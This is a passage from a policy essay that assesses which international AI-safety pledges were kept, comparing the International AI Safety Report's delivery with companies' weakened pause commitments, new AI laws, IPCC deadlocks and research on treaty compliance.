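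The clearest retreat came on 24 February 2026, three weeks after the second edition of the International AI Safety Report, when version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy dropped the company's pledge to pause training. The original policy, from September 2023, required Anthropic to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it could not keep up with its own safety procedures, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. The pledge also covered deployment, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI. Anthropic confirmed that it would "no longer abide by" the commitment, citing "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation, Firstpost reported.

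Anthropic explained more fully in its announcement that ambiguous test results had made it hard to persuade anyone else to act, that the political climate had turned against regulation, and that one company could not meet the strictest safeguards alone. As an example, it cited a RAND report that described security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible" and likely to need help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have formally kept the pause pledge by writing easier safeguards for its future models, but it argued that this would have undermined the policy's purpose.

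Anthropic has replaced the pledge with a policy that separates what it will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It publishes a roadmap of safety goals, which it calls "nonbinding but publicly-declared", and promises a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. Outside experts must review these reports in some circumstances. Observers will learn more about the risks Anthropic is taking than they did under the old policy, but the new one constrains the company much less because it no longer has a rule that would make it stop.

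It is less clear that Anthropic broke the commitments it made to governments at Seoul. It had made the pause pledge on its own, eight months before the summit, and when it changed course it published its reasons, as the Seoul text requires. It would break the stricter Seoul promise if it developed or deployed a model whose risks it could not keep below its thresholds. But a company gives up little by making a commitment that it can withdraw shortly before keeping it becomes difficult.

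The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, like Anthropic, had weakened or voided pledges to pause on their own if their models approached danger levels. Some had made their pledges depend on what competitors do. Stelling and colleagues had warned about similar wording a few months earlier, because if several companies measure acceptable risk against their rivals, one that lowers its standards allows the others to do the same.

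By mid-2026 the companies' offer had changed from a unilateral pause to a collective one. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause. According to the institute, all of them made this conditional on well-funded companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopping at the same time under terms each could verify. This may be a reasonable position for a company that thinks a lone pause would only give the lead to a less careful rival, but it means the company can no longer deliver the pause by itself.

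### Laws and the promise of national policies

Some governments have made parts of the voluntary system compulsory. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework, as quoted by METR. The state can fine developers up to $1 million each time they violate their own frameworks. The EU's AI Act imposes legal duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, who can show that they comply by signing a code of practice and giving the EU's AI Office a framework that meets its criteria. New York's RAISE Act also draws on the companies' frameworks, according to GovAI.

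Probably the largest success of the company commitments is that legislators could require an existing type of document, which is simpler than inventing a new one. Anthropic says it had hoped its policy would encourage such laws. The laws also go beyond publication, because a Californian developer now has a legal duty to follow what it has written.

It is uncertain how much the duty will constrain developers. Stelling and colleagues note that it remains unclear what counts as a violation. A framework full of phrases like "may consider" is hard to violate, and fining companies for breaking their own rules gives them a reason to write fewer. Anthropic addresses the new requirements partly through a separate compliance framework, so the law may not hold it to everything in its better-known policy. In Europe, developers give their frameworks to regulators, and the public may never see them.

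These laws are the best evidence of whether the Declaration's promise of risk-based national policies was kept. The EU has such a policy, but the European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, two and a half years before the summit. California and New York were not parties to the Declaration. In February 2026, Anthropic judged that safety discussions had yet to gain meaningful traction in the US federal government.

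Federal officials could still act forcefully when they wanted to. In June 2026 Anthropic released a model called Fable 5 to the public, and within days the US Commerce Department ordered its suspension under an export-control directive, citing national security, according to the Future of Life Institute. Similar restrictions later applied to an OpenAI model. No voluntary pledge had stopped a release so abruptly. But officials used a power designed for controlling exports, and an order against one product does not establish in advance which risks are unacceptable for every developer.

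The Declaration sets no minimum standard for keeping the promise, so governments could claim to have kept it whether they had passed a detailed law, had issued a page of guidance or were still considering what to do.

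## Why the report was delivered

Bengio's team delivered the report that governments promised at Bletchley, and then a second edition. Governments and companies kept their promises about conduct only in part, or worded them so loosely that nobody can tell whether they kept them. At least six things could explain the difference, and each has implications for other cases.

| Explanation | What should also be true if it is right |
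|---|---|
| One government paid for the work and staffed it | Products with one sponsor get finished, even when other backers leave |
| No government could veto the text | Texts that need every government's consent fail or come late when governments disagree |
| The report cost other governments little and bound them to nothing | Governments and companies also keep their other cheap promises |
| It had a named chair and a date tied to a summit | Other promises with someone in charge and a summit deadline do well |
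| Failure would have been visible | Promises that outsiders can easily check do well |
| The scientists wanted to write it | Experts finish the work they care about, whatever governments do |

Several of these explanations can be true together, and all of them fit the report's delivery. Telling them apart requires cases where only some of the conditions held.

The UK government's procedures of February 2024 do not mention money, so the claim about a single sponsor needs other support. AISI supplied most of the Secretariat, and the technology department hired Mila to recruit the experts. Pouget and Dennis also write that the UK led the other countries in launching the report. Nothing suggests that another government paid a comparable share.

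### The American refusal

The United States declined to back the second edition, and Bengio's team published it anyway. Both the sponsor explanation and the veto explanation predict this, because the report did not depend on American money and the American nominee had no vote. The UK government's procedures leave it to each country to nominate someone to the Expert Advisory Panel and set no minimum number of members, so a government's departure only leaves a seat empty.

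This is a weaker test than it looks. The United States also quit the UN's climate panel, the IPCC, in January 2026, according to *Inside the deadlock at the world's top climate science body* (2026). It had been the panel's biggest funder, and the trust fund that pays for developing countries to take part depends entirely on voluntary government contributions, according to the IPCC. The panel has kept working, so an assessment can evidently survive the loss of a major backer, even one that was paying.

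If a text needs the consent of the United States, a US objection can stop it. In late October 2025, governments met for five days to approve the summary of the UN Environment Programme's *Global Environment Outlook* (GEO-7), a large scientific review. Governments negotiate these summaries line by line and can approve them only by consensus. Saudi Arabia and the United States opposed references to phasing out fossil fuels, and the meeting ended without a summary, according to eNCA's *Fight over fossil fuels nixes key text of UN environment report*. The scientists' full report still came out.

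The American government refused to endorse two scientific texts within a few months of each other. Only one of them needed its agreement, and that one failed, while the other appeared on schedule.

GEO-7 also makes it easier to separate the possible causes than the AI report does. Its summary and full report shared the same organisation, scientists and subject, but only the summary, which needed consensus, failed. *We need stronger international cooperation, not less*, an interview from the University of Bern's Centre for Development and Environment, attributes the failure to approval by consensus, which lets a few delegations block a text on procedural grounds without disputing the evidence. However, the summary is the part politicians read, so governments would have fought harder over it under almost any rules.

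Governments also don't always use their power to block a text, because they can let it through and disown it afterwards. In October 2018 the climate panel adopted its summary on 1.5°C of warming after a week of hard negotiation, although the United States refused to endorse the findings, according to *Contentious issues at IPCC 1.5°C Report approval meeting* (Bose and Raman, 2018).

### How the climate panel approves its reports

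Sunak had offered the climate panel as his model. Its member governments have far more control over its reports, at both the start and the end of the process, than the Bletchley governments have over Bengio's.

Under the IPCC's procedures (IPCC, 2013), a meeting of experts drafts an outline. The member governments then decide whether to have a report and agree on its scope, outline, schedule and budget. An elected bureau picks the authors, largely from lists that governments and observer organisations supply. Experts review the first draft, and governments and experts review the second. Governments comment once more on the Summary for Policymakers, a short version for ministers and officials.

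Delegates then meet to approve the summary line by line, working until they agree on the wording. The scientists are present to check that every change still matches the underlying report. The synthesis report, which ends each cycle, has a summary of five to ten pages and a longer text of 30 to 50 pages. Delegates adopt the longer text section by section, about a page or less at a time. The procedures allow five to seven working days for both.

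Governments only "accept" the full scientific reports, which means they agree, without debating individual lines, that the chapters are comprehensive, objective and balanced. Each report's cover has to state that governments have not approved it in detail.

Governments care about the lines because the summary is the part people use, and its sentences appear in ministers' speeches and press coverage. *The Politics of Approval*, a scholarly study of these sessions, describes the meeting as the last chance to shape the report. In return for this control, governments endorse the report, and the IPCC (2024) explains in a factsheet that their endorsement underpins its standing. A minister whose delegation has agreed to every sentence cannot easily dismiss the findings later.

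Formally, no single government has a veto in the IPCC. The panel's governing principles require members to use their best endeavours to reach consensus. If they can't, the panel records differing views on a report and settles procedural questions under the general regulations of the World Meteorological Organization, one of its two parent bodies. In practice, members keep negotiating, which gives a determined minority much of the power of a veto.

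Texts that need every government's consent can still get published, so a strong version of the veto explanation is false. The climate panel has completed six cycles of reports, and governments approved the latest synthesis in Interlaken, Switzerland, in March 2023, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–19 March 2023* (2023).

### The dispute over the seventh assessment

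The seventh cycle has gone much worse. Governments have been unable to agree on when the reports should appear, a dispute that began long before there was any summary to approve.

The IPCC's assessment cycle formally started in July 2023. In Istanbul in January 2024, governments agreed on 2029 for the synthesis report but not on dates for the three main reports that come before it, on the physical science, the impacts of climate change and ways to limit it. Carbon Brief's *IPCC* reports that most governments accepted a faster timetable and a few "strenuously objected". Further meetings in Sofia, Hangzhou, Lima and Bangkok also ended without agreement on those dates.

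A sixth session, in Addis Ababa in October 2026, broke off without agreement on the dates or the budget, according to Down To Earth's *IPCC fails to agree on climate science report timeline for sixth time* (2026). When delegates resumed online in December, they agreed a budget for 2027 and put off the decision on dates until a meeting in Singapore in March 2027, according to Europa Press' *El IPCC sigue sin acordar el calendario de trabajo* (2026).

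A table in Carbon Brief's *Q&A* on the standoff shows that governments took between seven and 23 months to fix the dates in the six earlier cycles. By December 2026, they had spent 41 months on this cycle without fixing them. Robert Vautard, a French climate scientist who co-chairs one of the three groups, said in *Inside the deadlock at the world's top climate science body* that the decision normally takes "a matter of minutes".

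Dozens of countries want all three reports in time for the second "global stocktake", the Paris Agreement's five-yearly review of countries' progress, which will be completed in 2028. India, Saudi Arabia, Russia and several others want two of the three in 2029. They argue that scientists in poorer countries need longer to publish their research, and that governments there need longer to review the drafts. Russia also argues that fitting the science to a negotiating calendar threatens the panel's independence.

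Supporters of 2028 suspect that oil producers want to avoid pressure to cut emissions. The group of least developed countries, which the delay would supposedly help, has also called it a betrayal. Kari de Pryck, who teaches at the University of Geneva, told Carbon Brief that there is clearly obstruction but that some points about inclusion are legitimate. Kenya's position supports her view, since it has also asked for more time and is not an oil power like Russia or Saudi Arabia.

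Whatever the motives, a minority of the 195 members has kept the dates unsettled for nearly three years. The damage so far is limited. The authors have kept drafting, and governments have approved the work one year at a time. In December, opponents of the 2028 date first proposed a partial budget that would have restricted the work, then gave way when China joined the majority, according to a French diplomatic source in La Nación's *ONU aprueba presupuesto para informes climáticos*. Accounts differ on how much of the work was saved. Europa Press reported that work could continue on every planned product, but UA.News' *Grupa klimatyczna ONZ odroczyła finansowanie kluczowych spotkań* (2026), relaying Climate Home News, reported that governments had deferred funding for some meetings that the main reports depend on.

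The UK published the first schedule itself, and the procedures gave Bengio the final say on scope, so he and his colleagues could narrow the second edition to emerging risks without getting thirty governments to agree. They published five reports of varying length between May 2024 and February 2026. By then, the climate panel's governments still had no dates for their main reports, although they had begun their cycle four months before the Bletchley summit.

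The comparison favors the AI team, because the climate reports are much larger and have hundreds of authors. But their size does not explain why a decision that used to take minutes has now taken years.

A likelier reason is that more now depends on the climate panel's reports. Its findings have fed into every major UN climate agreement for three decades, and international courts cite them. In December 2023 countries finishing the first stocktake formally invited the panel to time its reports to fit the next one. The quarrel over dates began a month later. The AI report is not attached to any treaty, target or review, so a government that dislikes its findings can ignore them, as the participants in Paris and Delhi largely did.

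This supports the explanation that the report was delivered because it bound governments to nothing, and it complicates the veto explanation. Governments may have let Bengio have the last word because so little depended on what he wrote. If an AI agreement relied on his findings to trigger restrictions, governments would probably want to approve the wording.

### What one government could finish alone

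AISI is the closest comparison to the report from the Bletchley summit. Sunak announced the institute on 26 October 2023 and launched it on 2 November. He needed no other government's agreement, and the UK could pay for it alone. AISI has since continued through two changes of prime minister. In July 2026, when Andy Burnham's new government broke up the technology department, AISI moved to the new Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet.

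The UK could open an institute in a week, but one part of AISI's work, testing models before release, depended on developers giving it access. That access came slowly and is still voluntary.

No single country could deliver the shared risk thresholds that ministers discussed at Seoul, because 27 countries and the EU had to agree on them, preferably with the companies as well. No common thresholds existed by December 2025.

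The AI report's own history includes a similar failure, since the participants do not seem to have agreed on a long-term home for the Secretariat. The Chair and most of the people involved are the same as for the report, but the UK cannot settle this question alone. Admittedly, nobody has much reason to hurry while the UK keeps paying.

| Product | Whose agreement it needed | Result |
|---|---|---|
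| International AI Safety Report | The UK and the Chair | Two full editions by February 2026 |
| AISI | The UK | Opened a week after the announcement |
| Companies' safety frameworks | Each company, for its own | 12 of 20 by December 2025 |
| GEO-7, full report | No consensus of governments | Published |
| GEO-7, summary | Every government present | Failed |
| Shared risk thresholds | 27 countries and the EU | None by December 2025 |
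| Long-term home for the Secretariat | The participating governments | None by October 2026 |
| Dates of the climate panel's main reports | The panel's 195 members | None by December 2026 |

These cases were chosen for convenience, not at random, so the pattern is suggestive at best. They also leave out an awkward case, the UN's scientific panel on AI. Finlay (2026), in *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*, noted that all 193 UN member states had set it up.

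The UN panel and the climate panel, which has completed six cycles, both show that a scientific report doesn't need a single national sponsor. The UN panel fits the veto explanation more easily. Governments had to agree to create the panel and appoint its members, but the members released their first report about five months after their appointment, which left little time for governments to negotiate a text line by line.

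### Deadlines, publicity and keen scientists

The companies' safety frameworks are the hardest case for almost every explanation. Each company could write its own framework without anyone else's consent, and doing so took few resources. The deadline was the Paris summit, and watchdog groups named the companies that missed it. Yet ten months after the deadline, eight of the twenty signatories still had no qualifying framework.

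Low cost, a summit deadline, the visibility of any failure and the ability to act alone were therefore not enough, even together. A promise probably also needed a sponsor that wanted to keep it. The UK had proposed the State of the Science report and wanted the credit for it, whereas some of the companies signed a text that others had drafted and may never have cared much about the result.

Deadlines seem to affect timing, and they help when the people who want the product also control the schedule. Bengio's team missed its own target date but was ready for the Paris summit. The shared thresholds were due at the same summit, but none were produced. For the climate panel, a political deadline has made agreement harder, because the governments that fear the 2028 stocktake have a reason to keep the panel's reports out of it.

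Much the same is true of having a named chair. The climate panel also has one, the British scientist Jim Skea, who has spent nearly three years trying to broker a timetable that he has no power to impose. Bengio's advantage was that he had the authority to settle disagreements among the advisers. His reputation may also have helped attract writers and governments, although the comparisons here don't isolate that effect.

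There is little evidence that the report was delivered because failure would have been visible. France, small island states and the least developed countries have publicly criticised the climate panel's deadlock, but the countries opposing them have not changed position. Embarrassment might work better on a single sponsor, which has nobody to share the blame. Yet the Labour government kept the AI report going when it could have dismissed it as a leftover from the Conservatives.

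The evidence is better for scientists' enthusiasm as an explanation, at least for some of what they produced. Bengio and his colleagues wrote the Key Updates even though no government had promised them, they weren't due at any summit, and few people would have noticed if they had never appeared. Climate scientists have shown the same commitment by volunteering their time and continuing to draft during the deadlock.

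But enthusiasm can't supply money or authority. The climate authors cannot set their own publication date. Suleyman and colleagues did not get the permanent AI panel they had proposed, despite their standing in the field. Nobody knows whether the UK's report would have appeared if Bengio had declined to chair it. The UK could probably have found another respected chair, though perhaps with a less energetic team.

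### Objections

Comparing the report with the conduct pledges as a whole is unfair. Companies alone made three of the seven conduct pledges, and companies face competitors who may gain if they slow down. Four of the seven had no deadline, so they could never be late. The report has a better record partly because it had a deadline.

The fairest single comparison is with the shared thresholds. Governments made both promises, both could have ended in a document, and both had the French summit as a target, but only the report was delivered. The two promises also differed in more than how many governments had to consent. The ministers at Seoul worded the thresholds promise much more weakly, and agreed thresholds would have put pressure on companies and national laws in a way that a review of evidence does not. These two differences could account for the result without the veto explanation.

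There is good evidence for a more damaging objection, that governments promised the report because it was easy. The UK had already commissioned Bengio when it published the promise, so part of what it promised was already under way. The promise also left out the difficult parts of the earlier proposals, such as joint authorship by governments' nominees and access to confidential company data.

If governments mostly promise what they are about to do anyway, they can have a good delivery record even if promising doesn't change what they do. The UK had written its own discussion paper on the capabilities and risks of frontier AI without an international pledge, so it might well have commissioned something like the Bengio report without one too.

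This objection has limits, because the easy conditions of November 2023 do not fully explain what came later, when ministers from another party had to decide whether to keep paying and the Americans withdrew. No one had firmly promised a second edition, either. Still, the project stayed cheap throughout, so the decision to continue it was unlikely to be hard.

The objection that the report was easy to deliver is mostly compatible with the other explanations. It was easy largely because one willing government could pay for it and no other could stop it. But the objection does undermine the lesson that governments could get better results by replacing promises about conduct with promises to produce documents. With the companies' frameworks, for example, a pledge to limit dangerous models became, in part, a pledge to publish a policy, and most companies that published one kept wide discretion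 over whether to pause.

Finally, the causes depended on one another. Because the UK was paying, it could write procedures that gave Bengio the final say, and other governments could accept those procedures because the report committed them to nothing. A single case cannot show how the report would have fared with only one of these features. GEO-7 comes closest to isolating the effect of needing governments' consent, but it concerns fossil fuels, which governments have fought over for decades.

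### The explanations that survive

The best-supported explanation combines two of the six. A government that wanted the report paid for it, and no other government had to consent to its publication. Neither condition is necessary, since the UN's AI panel has no single sponsor and the climate panel has often delivered reports that governments approved line by line. But together they explain why the report survived an election, disagreements among experts and the loss of US support, and they also fit the case of AISI.

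Low stakes probably mattered too, mainly because they gave other governments little reason to interfere with the UK and Bengio. This is harder to test, because no comparable AI assessment has had real consequences. The summit dates explain the timing of the editions better than the fact that they were published. The scientists' commitment explains the Key Updates and perhaps the speed of the work. There is the least evidence for fear of visible failure, although it may have influenced British ministers without leaving a public record.

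Future events could test this account. If the UK stopped paying and nobody replaced it, the editions should stop, even if Bengio's team wanted to continue. If the participants moved the report to a body whose members approve the text, it should run late whenever they disagree. And if governments ever tie the report to binding rules on AI, they can be expected to ask for the veto they did without in 2023.

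## What other international pledges show about which promises are kept

The UK could finish the International AI Safety Report because it paid for the work and did not need other governments' consent to publish. This one case doesn't show how often governments keep their promises, or whether they are generally more likely to keep a promise to produce a report than a promise to change their behaviour. Researchers have studied compliance with international agreements for decades, but they have mostly studied treaties, which are legally binding, unlike the AI pledges, so the comparison is loose. Their main dispute is over what a good compliance record means, and that question applies directly to the AI report.

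### Whether countries mean to keep their promises

In *On Compliance* (1993), Chayes and Chayes argued that countries generally intend to keep the agreements they sign. Governments have little time to recalculate the costs and benefits of every rule, so officials follow an agreed rule by default. Countries also negotiate the text themselves, often for years, so it already partly reflects their interests. And officials, like most people, feel that they ought to obey the law.

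Chayes and Chayes treated states' intention to comply as a working assumption that helps people design better treaties. They admitted that nobody could prove it by counting. Iraq, for example, had invaded Iran and Kuwait but had respected its borders with Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia, and there is no obvious way to turn those facts into a compliance rate.

They wrote that when countries do fall short, the usual causes are unclear wording, a lack of capacity and the time that change takes. For example, the international trade rules of the 1970s banned import quotas, so American lawyers devised an arrangement in which Japanese steelmakers "volunteered" to limit their sales to the United States. Whether that broke the rules is debatable. A government may also need years to pass a law and set up a regulator, so an early count can make its record look worse than it will turn out to be.

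Unclear wording explains much of the record on the AI conduct pledges, three of which are too vague to judge. Time may explain some of it, since developers gave AISI access to their models only gradually. Lack of capacity explains less, because companies that can build leading models, such as Mistral and Zhipu, could presumably have written a safety framework.

These causes do not fit every treaty either. The 1999 Gothenburg Protocol on air pollution in Europe was clearly worded and gave its members enough time, and members with more political capacity did not comply any better.

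### Why a good record can mislead

In *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?* (1996), Downs, Rocke and Barsoom accepted that compliance is generally high and that few treaties have much enforcement behind them, but they rejected the conclusion that enforcement is unimportant.

Governments rarely spend years negotiating a treaty that they expect everyone to break, so a good compliance record may only show that they chose undemanding treaties. The 1996 paper "Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?" illustrates the problem with school orchestras. A school board member wants to know whether cutting rehearsals has harmed her district's orchestras. She counts the mistakes at fifteen concerts there and at fifteen in a district that made no cuts, and finds few in either. But the orchestras with fewer rehearsals may have switched to easier music.

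To allow for this, Downs and colleagues proposed measuring an agreement's "depth of cooperation" by how far it requires countries to depart from what they would have done without it. In their model, two countries each charge a 100% tariff on the other's goods and agree to lower it. Each could gain for a while by raising its own tariff again, and only the threat of retaliation deters it. As the agreed cut gets larger, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the agreement, so the threatened retaliation has to last longer. With the values they chose, the threat of two periods of high tariffs can sustain a 5% cut, but even the threat of permanent retaliation can't sustain a cut of more than about 37%.

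They found a similar pattern in history. SALT II, a nuclear arms agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union, limited missile launchers but allowed the number of weapons to grow by 50–70%. When trade agreements became more demanding, members also made it easier to punish violations. The Washington naval treaty of the 1920s was unusually ambitious, and Japan, Italy and the United States all built warships heavier than they had agreed or announced.

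Two later arms agreements, one on intermediate-range missiles and one on strategic weapons, are hard to reconcile with the theory because they required deep cuts but had little enforcement. Downs and colleagues replied that the Soviet political system had since collapsed, so nobody could say how much of the change the agreements had caused.

By that standard, the promise of the AI report was very shallow, since the work was already under way and other governments had little to do. That it was kept is therefore weak evidence that the same governments would keep a demanding promise. The companies' pledge at Seoul not to develop a model whose risks stay too high is much deeper, because a company that keeps it may fall behind one that doesn't, and the text sets no penalty for breaking it. Anthropic cited competition when it gave up its own pause pledge, as the theory would predict.

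The theory fits the report itself less well. Downs and colleagues wrote about agreements in which each side can gain by cheating while the others comply. The UK had nothing to gain by not publishing a report it had proposed and wanted.

Chayes and Chayes had defended undemanding agreements as a way to begin. In 1985 countries signed a convention on the ozone layer that required little beyond cooperation on research and policy. Two years later, as the science became clearer, they agreed in the Montreal Protocol to halve their consumption of CFCs, the main chemicals damaging the ozone layer, by 2000. In 1990 they agreed to stop using them by the same date. Supporters of the AI report hoped that shared evidence would also lead to joint action on AI.

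Downs and colleagues used the same example for the opposite purpose. They cited economists who thought polluters were already prepared to cut CFCs, and most of the cuts came before countries had ratified the Montreal Protocol. The disagreement is about what would have happened without the agreement, which nobody can observe. There has been no such progression in AI so far. The texts governments agreed in Paris and Delhi were less specific about severe risks than those from Bletchley and Seoul.

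### What treaties achieve

A country can fully keep a promise without solving the problem. Chayes and Chayes noted that members of the international whaling convention had kept to their quotas, but the whale population crashed because the quotas were too high.

In *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022) examined whether treaties affect the problems they address. They searched 11 databases and reviewed 24,096 records, as Hoffman explained in Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*. They found 224 studies with numerical estimates of a treaty's impact and combined the results of the 82 stronger ones on a common statistical scale.

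Poirier and Hoffman report in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, a summary for policymakers, that only treaties on trade and finance consistently did what they were meant to do. The researchers found no measurable effect overall for treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime matters or security. The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child was even associated with increases in child labour. They suggest that repressive governments may sign such treaties for diplomatic credit, knowing that they will face few consequences for ignoring them.

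Outside trade and finance, the only feature of a treaty's design that seemed to help was enforcement, including financial sanctions and expulsion from treaty bodies. Provisions for complaints, oversight and transparency were not associated with better results. This is discouraging for AI policy because governments rely heavily on companies to publish safety frameworks and reports about their own models. California's fines for developers that violate their frameworks are closer to the enforcement that seemed to work.

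Two other results bear on the AI summits. Treaties negotiated by more countries tended to have smaller effects, perhaps because negotiators weaken a text to accommodate everyone, though Poirier and Hoffman call this evidence only suggestive. Effects were larger when measured from a treaty's signing than from its ratification or entry into force. Hoffman and his colleagues infer that treaties work mainly through the contact and shared expectations that negotiation creates. If so, a summit that produces only a political declaration could still change what governments do, which is roughly what Bengio argued before the Delhi summit.

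These results have limits. Poirier and Hoffman accept that researchers may not have studied some treaties rigorously enough to detect a benefit. Countries also choose which treaties to join, so a useful treaty can look harmful if the countries with the worst problems are keener to sign. Treaties with enforcement may differ from the rest in other ways too, such as how much their members wanted them to succeed.

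### How the G7 scores its own kind of promise

The promises leaders make at G7 summits are closer to the AI pledges because they are political and have no legal force. The G7 Research Group, a network of volunteers based at the University of Toronto, has graded them every year since 1996.

For its latest report, *2025 G7 Kananaskis Summit Final Compliance Report* (van Nieuwstadt and Goheen, 2026), the group selected 20 of the 148 commitments from the summit in Kananaskis, Canada. It looked for public evidence that each of the seven countries and the EU had acted on them between June 2025 and June 2026. A member scored +1 for full compliance, 0 for partial compliance or work in progress, and −1 for doing nothing or acting against the commitment. The group also gives the average as a percentage, with partial compliance worth 50%.

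Average compliance with the Kananaskis commitments was 80%, compared with 90–96% for the previous four summits. *G7 France*, a publication for the 2026 summit in Évian, gives an all-time average of 78%. These averages are higher than the rate of full compliance because a government gets half marks for work in progress. Of the 160 individual grades for Kananaskis, 106 (about two-thirds) were for full compliance, 45 for partial compliance and nine for failure.

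Whether members kept a promise depended a lot on how demanding it was. All eight got full marks for promoting investment in quantum technology and for "taking actions that support biological diversity and restore nature", which almost any conservation programme would satisfy. Two commitments on AI, to help small businesses adopt it and to use it to improve energy systems, scored 88% each, but neither required anyone to limit a risk.

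The lowest score, 31%, went to the leaders' promise to write a roadmap for a market in critical minerals, with criteria for a minimum standard. No member complied fully, and France, Germany and Japan got failing grades. Governments had to agree on the criteria, and the text also called for collaboration with industry, producing countries, Indigenous Peoples and unions. Governments had similar difficulty with the shared AI risk thresholds that ministers discussed at Seoul.

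The Toronto scores cannot show whether summits change what governments do. The analysts record what happened after a summit, and some governments would have acted the same way without one. Leaders also choose their own commitments, so, as Downs and colleagues would point out, a high average may again reflect commitments that were easy to keep.

### When every country must write its own report

The G7 roadmap is a reason to doubt that governments keep promises to produce documents. Agreements that require each country to write its own document provide much more evidence.

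Under the Paris Agreement on climate change, countries must submit a new national plan every five years. The latest plans, with targets for 2035, were due on 10 February 2025. By coincidence, the Paris AI summit opened and the companies' safety frameworks were due on the same day.

Hardly any governments met the deadline. Carbon Brief's *95% of countries miss UN deadline to submit 2035 climate pledges* (2025) counted 13 of the 195 parties, while IISD's *15 of 195 Parties to Paris Agreement Meet Deadline* (2025) counted 15 by the deadline and 17 by 19 February. The later figures in the table come from the *2025 NDC Synthesis Report* (2025) by UNFCCC, the UN's climate secretariat; Mongabay-India's *As global emissions start to drop, UN warns acceleration on climate action* (2025); UNDP, the UN's development agency; and The Tribune's *Climate pledges put world off track* (2026).

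| Date | Parties with a new climate plan | Share of all parties |
|---|---|---|
| 10 February 2025 (deadline) | 13 or 15 | 7–8% |
| 30 September 2025 | 64 | 33% |
| 9 November 2025 | 113 | 58% |
| 31 December 2025 | 128 | 66% |
| 31 August 2026 | 154 | 79% |

The jump in the autumn of 2025 is partly due to how parties are counted, because the EU and its 27 members share one plan. But according to UNDP, 53 parties submitted in November alone, around the time of the UN's annual climate conference. The conference seems to have worked far better as a deadline than the official date. More than 50 other parties were expected to submit then but delayed until 2026 for political and practical reasons.

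Both theories of compliance help to explain the delays. Sudan told the Paris Agreement's compliance committee that civil war had stopped its preparations, according to *45 länder saknar fortfarande nya klimatplaner* (2026), a report in the Swedish environmental magazine Miljö & Utveckling. Chayes and Chayes had this sort of incapacity in mind. But twelve of the 45 countries still without a new plan in July 2026 had not answered the committee's repeated questions, and the committee can't punish them. Poverty can't be the whole explanation, since the United States and the UK were the only G7 countries to submit on time.

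A climate plan is also harder to write than a report of facts, because a government has to decide how far to cut its emissions. The Montreal Protocol is a simpler test, because it required members to report the amount of ozone-damaging chemicals they used each year. Four years after countries signed it, only about half the members had reported in full. Most of the others were developing countries that could not collect the figures without help, according to Chayes and Chayes.

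Governments have also been slow to submit plans for protecting nature. Two years after the deadline for new pledges, only 58% of countries had submitted one, according to Dunne (2026) in *COP17*. A fuller comparison would include the periodic reports that human-rights treaties require and the yearly declarations under the Biological Weapons Convention, which each government also has to prepare itself.

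The UK's statement promising the AI report listed 29 countries and the EU, and the UK funded one team to write the report for everyone. If each of them had instead promised its own report, and done as well as countries did with their climate plans, about two reports would have arrived on time and around ten would still have been missing more than ten months later. The Bletchley governments are richer than average, so they might have done better, though probably not by much, judging by the G7 countries' record.

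The climate system also has a central team, the UN secretariat. In 2025 it published its summary of the new national plans even though two-thirds of the parties had not submitted one. The plans it had covered only about 30% of global emissions, and it warned against drawing broad conclusions about the world from so few. A central team that depends on governments for its material can publish on schedule and still have little to report. Bengio's writers avoided this problem by working mainly from published research, though they depended on companies for much of the evidence about the newest models.

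Even a complete set of documents would not guarantee that governments do what the documents describe, or that doing it would be enough. If governments carry out the 154 parties' plans, emissions will fall by about 6% between 2019 and 2035, or 9% if they also meet the targets that depend on conditions such as outside support. Scientists say a cut of roughly 60% is needed to keep warming near 1.5°C, according to The Straits Times' *World’s climate pledges would cut emissions a tenth of what’s needed* (2026).

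### A forecast from three dates

Anyone predicting whether the next AI report will be on time can start with a base rate, which is how often something happened in comparable past cases. The series has had three target dates.

| Edition | Target | Published | On time? | Within a month of the target? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interim report | Second quarter of 2024 | 17 May 2024 | Yes | Yes |
| First full report | Fourth quarter of 2024 | 29 January 2025 | No | Yes |
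| Second edition | Before the Delhi summit of February 2026 | 3 February 2026 | Yes | Yes |

Bengio's team met two of the three targets strictly, and all three if a month's delay is acceptable. The simplest estimates are therefore 67% and 100%, but nobody should be certain of anything after three cases. Laplace's rule of succession, named after the French mathematician, is a standard correction for small samples:

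estimated chance of success next time = (successes + 1) / (trials + 2)

The rule adds one success and one failure to the observed cases. This follows from assuming, before looking at any cases, that every success rate from 0 to 100% is equally likely. The rule gives (2 + 1) / (3 + 2) = 0.60 for the strict count and (3 + 1) / (3 + 2) = 0.80 for the lenient count.

Both numbers are imprecise because they are based on only three cases. Under the same assumption, there is a 90% chance that the true rate lies between about 25% and 90% on the strict count, and between about 47% and 99% on the lenient one.

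The third target is also doubtful, because the UK had promised only one report. The Delhi date is better described as a target inferred from the team's habit of publishing before summits than as a promise. Without that target, the strict count is one success in two, the lenient count is two in two, and the estimates fall to 0.50 and 0.75.

A more serious problem is that the cases aren't independent. Laplace's rule treats them like repeated tosses of one coin, where no toss affects another. But the three editions had the same sponsor, the same Chair and much the same procedures, and the writers of each could build on the one before. Three successes under one arrangement are weaker evidence than three under different arrangements, because they may all have the same cause, the UK's willingness to pay. If that changed, the next edition could fail despite the good record.

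A forecaster could reasonably start with a 60–80% chance that the team meets the next date it announces, then adjust. The five publications by February 2026, including the two Key Updates, are a reason to go higher. The report has no permanent home and no firm commitment to a third edition, which are reasons to go lower, at least on whether a third edition will appear at all.

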